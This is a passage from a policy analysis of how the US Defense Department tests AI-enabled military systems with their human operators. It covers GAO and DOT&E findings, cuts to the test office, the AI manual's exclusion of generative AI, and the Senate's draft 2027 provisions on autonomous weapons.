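Outside these five programs, GAO examined the Navy's testing of new ships and found that the service's policies do not ensure that people who work in ship operations are consistently represented in planning and carrying out tests. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Navy to Improve Operational Testing Processes, Infrastructure for New Vessels*, the Navy may therefore be unable to guarantee that testing reflects the fleet's needs. The finding concerns the Navy's policies, and individual programs may do better than the policies require. It isn't specific to AI, but the Navy has no obvious reason to include sailors more consistently when it tests AI on a ship.

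In a separate report, the one with the 13 recommendations on testing and acquisition policy, GAO reviewed program documents as well as policy. According to ExecutiveGov, GAO found that acquisition and test strategies did not reflect the product development practices it recommends, which include steady input from users. GAO's auditors can read strategies that the public can't, so this finding is the closest thing to an outside answer to the first question. It is indirect, because a strategy can neglect GAO's preferred methods, many of which concern digital engineering, and still include a sound trial with operators.

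In December 2022 the Navy decided to base its production decision for the MQ-25 Stingray, an uncrewed carrier aircraft, on an early assessment that used data from 2019 to 2021. The data came from a prototype that Boeing owned, operated and paid for. DOT&E called the assessment inadequate for that decision, citing, among other reasons, significant differences between the prototype and the later design. Flights by Boeing's staff also could not have shown how sailors would manage the aircraft from a crowded carrier, although using company operators was not necessarily improper, since an early assessment need not involve military users.

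The Inspector General criticized the Navy over another uncrewed aircraft, the MQ-4C Triton, which patrols the oceans. The Navy declared initial operational capability for the Triton before an initial phase of testing and despite several important deficiencies, according to Defense Daily's *MQ-4C Approved For Initial Use Despite Deficiencies That Could Prevent Mission Success*. This is the clearest public example of a service putting a system to use before testing it. But AI is not the main feature of either aircraft, and neither criticism is about how well operators performed.

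### Records that outsiders cannot read

According to the annual report, the office approved 28 test strategies, but these are generally not public, so readers cannot check whether any of them mentions operators such as gunners. Many of the full evaluations are classified. Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy could use a report showing that crews accept most of an AI system's false labels at dusk to decide when to attack.

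The rest of the record has become harder to reach. By law, the annual report to Congress from the operational test office (DOT&E) must be unclassified, and the department must post such reports on a public website. POGO, a government watchdog group, found that the office's publications page had a menu of every annual report since 2000 as recently as May 14 but later lost it. A saved copy of DOT&E's website still lists all the reports, including the one from March 2026. But DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026), a web page dated July 2, 2026, lacks the menu, which supports POGO's account. That page offers the current list of programs under oversight only to people with a military access card. The 2025 annual report prints an older list in an appendix.

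Congress asked the office to report within 60 days on how its reorganization had affected testing, but as of May 2026 the office had not done so, according to Scanlon. The office keeps its test data in a system that the Institute for Defense Analyses manages under contract, and GAO asked whether the office should have its own repository.

The lack of a public test result therefore means little by itself. The test may never have taken place, its results may be secret, or the program may not have had to run it.

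### The public record of senior reviews

The same problem affects the approvals that Directive 3000.09 requires for certain autonomous weapons. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service stated that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, and the Pentagon's spokesperson said that none had been required to. The department has since rewritten the directive and invested in many more autonomous systems, so the 2019 statements are a poor guide to how many reviews have taken place. The department does not routinely disclose the results, and as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have publicly named a weapon that passed or failed.

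Air Launched Effects, a family of armed and unarmed drones that can act without direct intervention by an operator, would be an obvious candidate for senior review, but the operational test office's 2025 entry on the program does not mention one. The Army might have classed the drones as semi-autonomous because an operator is meant to choose the targets, or the Deputy Secretary might have granted a waiver. The officials might also have held the first review in private, and the second is not due until shortly before fielding. Each of these would be lawful under the directive, but would look the same in the public record as a failure to hold a required review.

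The secrecy matters for human-system integration because the second review depends on a demonstration of human judgment. Without the results, nobody outside the department can learn what officials have accepted as a demonstration, how many operators took part or how well they did. The department could release some of this information without exposing any weapon's weaknesses. A yearly count of reviews, waivers and refusals would be enough to replace the 2019 statement.

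## Exemptions, staffing and the power to enforce the guidance

Outsiders cannot read most test strategies, so they depend on officials inside the department to enforce the rules about operators. For programs on the Oversight List, the operational test office can block a weak strategy or plan. The list covered 173 systems at the end of fiscal year 2025, many of them ships, aircraft and vehicles, while GAO counted 378 uses of AI a few months later. Most of the department's AI is probably not on the list, although "systems" and "uses" are different units.

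For all other systems, officials closer to the program enforce the guidance. The Department of Defense's AI manual directs the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment to "enforce" it for systems where that official decides whether the program proceeds. The heads of the services and agencies follow it through their own acquisition executives, program managers and test agencies. If the Army buys the gunner's recognition aid as a small sight upgrade, it sets the requirement, pays for and runs the trial, and approves the result. The main check is that the Army's test agency doesn't answer to the program manager.

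The manual is also unclear about who can approve exceptions. It lets the operational test office approve them for systems on the list but names nobody who can do so for other systems. On a strict reading, a small program off the list can never get an exception, so the sight upgrade would be held to a more rigid standard than a new fighter. The department is very unlikely to have intended that, and a program office could just as easily conclude that its own superiors may grant an exception.

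Programs can also leave the list, as the Army's Air Launched Effects drones did when they moved to a faster acquisition route.

### Generative AI and reinforcement learning

The AI manual does not apply to generative AI, which produces new text, images or code; reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards; or "other advanced types of AI". The Department of Defense says it will update the manual when test procedures for these techniques mature, but gives no date. The manual isn't entirely consistent about these exclusions, because it tells testers to plan for a fault of the excluded systems, "hallucinations", which its glossary defines as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

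Instruction 5000.98, Manual 5000.100 and, for weapons, Directive 3000.09 still apply to programs that use these techniques. But the programs do not have to address the AI manual's eight matters on human-machine integration, which include the user's ability to notice and react to unexpected behavior. They also do not need a human-machine teaming evaluation strategy.

There is a reasonable case for waiting, because testers can't score a generative assistant's reports by counting correct labels. Suppose the recognition aid gains an assistant that turns its labels into a report for the platoon leader, such as "two tanks, moving east, 1,800 meters away, north of the farm." The report makes five claims (number, type, direction, distance and place). If each is right 98 times in 100 and the errors are independent, the whole report is right about 90 times in 100. Unlike a label, which is either right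 or wrong, a report can also be mostly right, leave out a vehicle, or change when the assistant sees the same scene again.

This case is much weaker for the parts of the manual that concern people. A tester can plant a wrong distance in every tenth report and count how many of these errors the platoon leader questions, without knowing how the model was trained. Most of the eight matters would likewise apply to the assistant. The department could have kept them for every kind of AI and excluded only the procedures for datasets and model scores.

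The manual is also unclear about mixed systems. It describes an AI-enabled system as containing several models and instructs testers to consider each one and their combined results. In the upgraded vehicle, the manual would cover one model but not the other, although the crew uses both at once. A tester who evaluated only the labels would miss a platoon leader acting on a badly worded report.

Other guidance covers some of these issues, and most of the concepts in CDAO's human-systems framework apply to chatbots as well as classifiers. In January 2025, CDAO announced the results of a pilot in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried out language models on two military medical tasks, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice. They reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. The participants were similar to the people who would use such tools, so the pilot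 resembled operator testing more than a benchmark would. But they were looking for faults, and clinicians doing that will find more errors than clinicians who are busy with patients.

According to LawAI, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standardized assessment framework for the AI models the Pentagon uses, guidelines for buying future models, and a steering committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating advanced AI. The framework could still leave out the people who use the models, just as scoring the recognition aid on stored images leaves out its users.

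The exclusion already affects software in wide use. GenAI.mil, the department's generative AI platform, offers department staff a choice of models for drafting, coding and analysis. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reported that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's generative model, in the capture of Venezuela's president in January and on the first day of the war with Iran. The effect of excluding reinforcement learning is harder to trace, because public accounts rarely include details of how contractors train drone software.

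The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defense authorization act, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would require yearly briefings to Congress on GenAI.mil, covering the number of users, the length of their prompts, how often they ask a follow-up question and which training modules they finish. These figures would measure how much and how elaborately people use the platform, but not how often an officer accepts a wrong answer. A rise in use would therefore look like success whether or not officers were catching its errors. Another section of the draft calls for an assessment of how AI affects service members' skills, which is closer to the concern about gunners who can no longer identify a vehicle by eye.

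The draft also requires binding security standards by December 2027 for AI agents, which carry out multistep tasks with little human help. The standards would cover an agent's permissions, monitoring for odd behavior and incident response. An agent could meet them all and still give its supervisor a bad plan that looks convincing.

### A smaller test office

In a memorandum of May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the operational test office cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in the office that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

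With 173 systems under oversight, each of the 46 people would have nearly four to review, even if they all did nothing else. Reviewers with that workload can still check that a strategy has a section on operators, but they have less time to ask why the section calls for only a questionnaire or whether six crews are enough.

The word "non-statutory" matters as much as the numbers. The law requires the office to oversee operational tests and report on them, but not to develop a trust questionnaire or pay for an experiment on when people rely on a software assistant, though researchers working for the office did both. Cutting such work would leave the office's legal duties unchanged but remove some of the tools for carrying them out. It would also delay the update to the AI manual, because someone has to develop the procedures for generative AI before they can mature.

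The argument for the cut is that the services have their own test agencies and a second layer of review takes time. This has some merit for routine upgrades but less for human factors, because CDAO found that programs' own strategies often treated them as an afterthought.

The office may face a second cut. The administration's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would reduce its funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reported, but Congress will decide whether that happens. In November 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommended about $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request in areas such as munitions, drones, shipbuilding and readiness. Operational testing is not among the priorities listed for that money, though the list is not exhaustive. The House's authorization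 bill has a section on the office's deputy directors, according to Bill Sponsor.

Congress had not settled the office's budget by early December 2026, although both chambers had made proposals. A stopgap law would generally keep programs funded at about the previous year's rate, postponing the worst of the cut. But the office is unlikely to start a three-year study of how gunners come to trust a new sight if it expects to lose two-thirds of its money.

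### CDAO's move and the orders to go faster

CDAO has never been able to stop a program. Its influence came from its expertise and from reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. In August 2025 the Deputy Secretary placed it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also oversees developmental testing.

The move could help operators, because one official now controls both the guidance on human factors and developmental testing, when a display is still easy to change. That official could make CDAO's measures a normal part of developmental tests, but is also responsible for getting new technology into service quickly. CDAO and the research office each have a seat on the working group that advises on senior reviews of autonomous weapons. Both now answer to the same official, so the group has one fewer independent view.

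The department's January 2026 AI strategy listed testing and certification among the obstacles to rapid fielding and created a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The AI manual and Instruction 5000.98 are the department's own rules, so in principle the board could waive the manual's provisions on operators, but not the operational testing that Title 10 requires of major programs.

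The White House memorandum of June 5, which ordered the update of Directive 3000.09, also told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI while "maintaining rigorous oversight". Small Wars Journal noted that the memorandum does not specify who should conduct the oversight or what it should involve. A program manager could therefore treat a week of trials with crews as either a barrier or oversight.

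In July Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to senior leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum of November 30 that set a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating. The planners were to consult Congress by the end of December about powers over acquisition. If Congress passes no law, the Secretary can delegate "available authorities as necessary", according to the memorandum.

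The memorandum describes the command's mission as rapidly building affordable uncrewed systems and adapting them, a description that does not mention testing. It also sets a December 4 deadline for directing the services on career fields for robotics. Specialized careers would help with operator testing, because testers may now have to guess what training and experience a typical drone operator will have. Once the services have defined the job, testers can recruit people who hold it.

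The Senate committee's draft proposes its own robotics command and goes further on testing. According to PolicyRisk, the commander would be the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems. The Arms Control Association reported that the same command would be responsible for joint training, doctrine and operational employment. The command would have real operators at hand and could test drones with them every week. But the commander would be judging equipment that the command wants to use, which the independence of the existing test agencies is meant to prevent. The operational test office could provide an independent assessment of systems on its list, if it has the staff.

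### The argument for lighter testing

The orders rest on an argument that its supporters seldom spell out. It has three premises:

1. Delay costs lives, because troops go without equipment that would protect them.
2. Formal trials with operators cause delay.
3. Use in the field reveals the same faults that a trial would.

If all three hold, the department should field AI quickly and fix it as soldiers complain. Each is partly true.

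Delay leads to deaths when the equipment works. If the recognition aid raises correct identifications from 84 in 100 to 88, crews make four extra mistakes in every 100 identifications for as long as they wait for it. But if its boxes distract gunners and the figure falls to 80, using the aid adds four mistakes in every 100. Whether to skip a trial therefore depends on how likely the aid is to make crews less accurate and how long a bad aid would stay in use.

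If a month-long trial would correctly show whether an aid is good or bad, skipping it gains a month of benefit from a good aid but allows a bad one to do harm until somebody notices.

| Time to notice a bad aid in the field | Skipping the trial pays only if the chance of a bad aid is below |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% |
| 3 months | 25% |
| 12 months | 8% |

The table assumes that a good aid helps as much as a bad one hurts. The chance of a bad aid is hard to know in advance, but military equipment often falls short. The operational test office judged only 3 of 13 systems suitable in fiscal year 2025. A system can be unsuitable just because it breaks down too often, so the other ten did not necessarily make their users perform worse. Still, the figure suggests that a program shouldn't assume its risk of a bad aid is under 8 percent.

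Operator trials cause delay, mostly because it takes time to arrange soldiers and a range. The trial itself can be short. If 20 crews each worked through 20 sightings an hour in a simulator, they would need six hours per crew to reach about 2,400 sightings, which can be enough to reveal an improvement from 84 to 88 percent. A careful tester would want more, because sightings by the same crew are not fully independent.

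The public record offers little evidence that testing delays programs. Immature technology delayed the Air Force's assessment of its command software and led the Army to cancel its Air Launched Effects demonstration. Testing can also save time by catching problems before they need costly rework, as the department's guidebook argues.

Supporters of speed have a stronger argument when it comes to cheap drones. If a manufacturer changes the software every month, a formal test that takes three months to arrange will always report on a version no longer in use. This is a good argument against one large test at the end, but a small group of trained operators could still spend two days testing each important change, using the same scenarios every time. CNAS's 2025 advice to revise metrics as a program proceeds is consistent with this approach.

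Field use reveals the same faults as testing, along with some that appear only in the field. An enemy will try tricks that no opposing force on a test range thought of, and soldiers will find uses the designers never planned. If a system breaks in the mud, soldiers will quickly notice.

Crews in combat discover some of the aid's mistakes more readily than others. If the aid labels an enemy tank as a truck and the tank fires, a crew that survives learns of the error. If the aid labels a farmer's truck as a tank and the gunner destroys it from two kilometers away, the crew may record a kill and trust the aid more. Field reports will therefore tend to include errors that endanger soldiers but miss those that kill civilians. Range trials reveal both kinds because the testers know what every vehicle is.

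An attack on an Iranian school in 2026 shows the harm that learning this way can do. It killed 175 people, most of them young girls, according to Small Wars Journal. Some people speculated that Claude had played a part. The technology scholar Kevin Baker put much more of the responsibility on Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, and the officials behind it. In his account, old information led Maven to target the school, which had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. He wrote that the speed of the system people had built made this failure deadly.

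If Baker is right, testers could have looked for this weakness beforehand by mixing outdated entries into a list of proposed targets and counting how many the officers caught while working at wartime pace. If officers caught few of them because the software doesn't show how old an entry is, a developer could fix that in an afternoon. Commanders would have learned from the trial how much protection the human check was giving them, though the trial would not have corrected the database and might not have saved the school.

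The argument for lighter testing works best where mistakes do little harm, somebody soon notices them, and the program can easily withdraw the software. A tool that drafts routine memos meets all three conditions, but the recognition aid fails the first two. For systems in between, the AI manual already contains some of what a faster approach would need. The Department of Defense requires program managers to set criteria that trigger new operational testing after fielding, and test organizations to support returning to an earlier version if performance deteriorates. A program could field the aid to one company under those provisions while trials continued. However, the program manager sets the criteria and could limit them to the software.

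### What the Senate committee would put into law

Congress could take some of these choices away from the department. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor quoted by Small Wars Journal, argued that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a Pentagon directive without Congress's approval. A statute would still apply if the department issued a new Directive 3000.09, and a board that waives non-statutory rules could not waive it.

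The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its draft 18 to 9 in June 2026. It was the committee's first attempt to regulate military AI and autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The draft would still make it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, with appropriate human oversight.

Under the U.S. Senate text, the Secretary would have to ensure that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and consistently monitor autonomous weapons that use AI. Prototypes and fielded systems would undergo routine testing throughout their lives. Operators would have to remain able to detect and avoid unintended behavior and to switch the system off. That duty comes close to requiring operator trials, because a program can show that people are able to detect faults only by exposing them to some. But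 the text doesn't specify what share of faults operators must catch or how quickly.

The draft also lists safeguards for individual systems. The Arms Control Association summarized them, and testers could turn each one into a trial. The ship's defensive gun serves as the example here:

| Safeguard | A trial with the gun's crew |
|---|---|
| Operators can supervise the weapon | Pause a drill and ask the crew what the gun is tracking |
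| People can intervene or end the use of force | Have the gun track a friendly aircraft and time the crew's response |
| Fail-safes allow manual control | Disable the software in mid-attack and see whether the crew can fight on |
| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | Introduce a sensor fault and see whether the crew notices |
| The weapon records its target data and logic | Have an investigator reconstruct a wrong engagement from the records |

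The committee softened these duties by applying them "to the maximum extent practicable" and requiring supervision during a mission only "when appropriate given system design". A munition that searches an area beyond radio range could be exempt from the supervision requirement because it was designed to work alone.

The attempt to define "appropriate" is less successful. The draft sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment". A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life or safety if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses moderate to high risk. These definitions classify weapons by risk rather than by the human judgment they require. The gun's makers can work out that it belongs in Level 2, but not how much a Level 2 crew must understand or how fast it must react.

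Software that is not itself a weapon has separate definitions, which do not account well for operators' mistakes. An AI capability reaches Level 2 if it uses certain private data or if its failure would severely affect the mission. The recognition aid would probably qualify, since a crew that misidentifies vehicles can't do its job. It is less clear that headquarters software that nominates targets would qualify, because one wrong entry could kill a family without affecting the mission. A payroll program with private records would qualify more certainly. The draft says that the levels exist to reduce risks to life, including harm to civilians, but the test for software does not mention those risks.

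Most of this language comes from a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the text published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) includes the two levels. The committee added a requirement that designers enable commanders and operators to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", a phrase from Senator Mark Kelly's proposal. Responsibility is harder to test than to assign, because a law can make a gunner responsible for every shot even if the display gives the gunner no realistic chance of spotting a false label.

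The Arms Control Association reported that the draft would write the existing review process for autonomous weapons into law. It would also make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that covered systems work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". The office would get this duty in the same year that the administration proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds. A new repository would collect data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses. That would make field use a better source of evidence, although crews can only report near misses they notice.

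A separate section of the U.S. Senate draft would change the alternative test pathway that Congress created for designated programs in the 2026 act. It would replace the wording on "software and covered hardware" with a reference to the department's software acquisition pathways, which appears to limit the alternative route to programs the department buys as software. The recognition aid's code might then follow one set of test procedures while the sight it runs in follows another, and the program would need to make sure that one of them included the gunner.

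The draft also shows how Congress can press the department to answer requests it has ignored. One section would withhold 15 percent of the research under secretary's travel money until the Secretary delivers a required strategy and a report on gaming and simulation. Congress could do the same to get the report on the test office's reorganization, which was still overdue in May 2026.

None of this was law in September, when the Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that Congress had not passed the 2027 authorization act. The House and Senate still had to reconcile their versions, and a provision that one chamber's committee approved can be dropped at that stage. The act does not appear to have become law as of early December 2026, so the duties to keep people able to supervise and stop these weapons still rest on the department's own rules.
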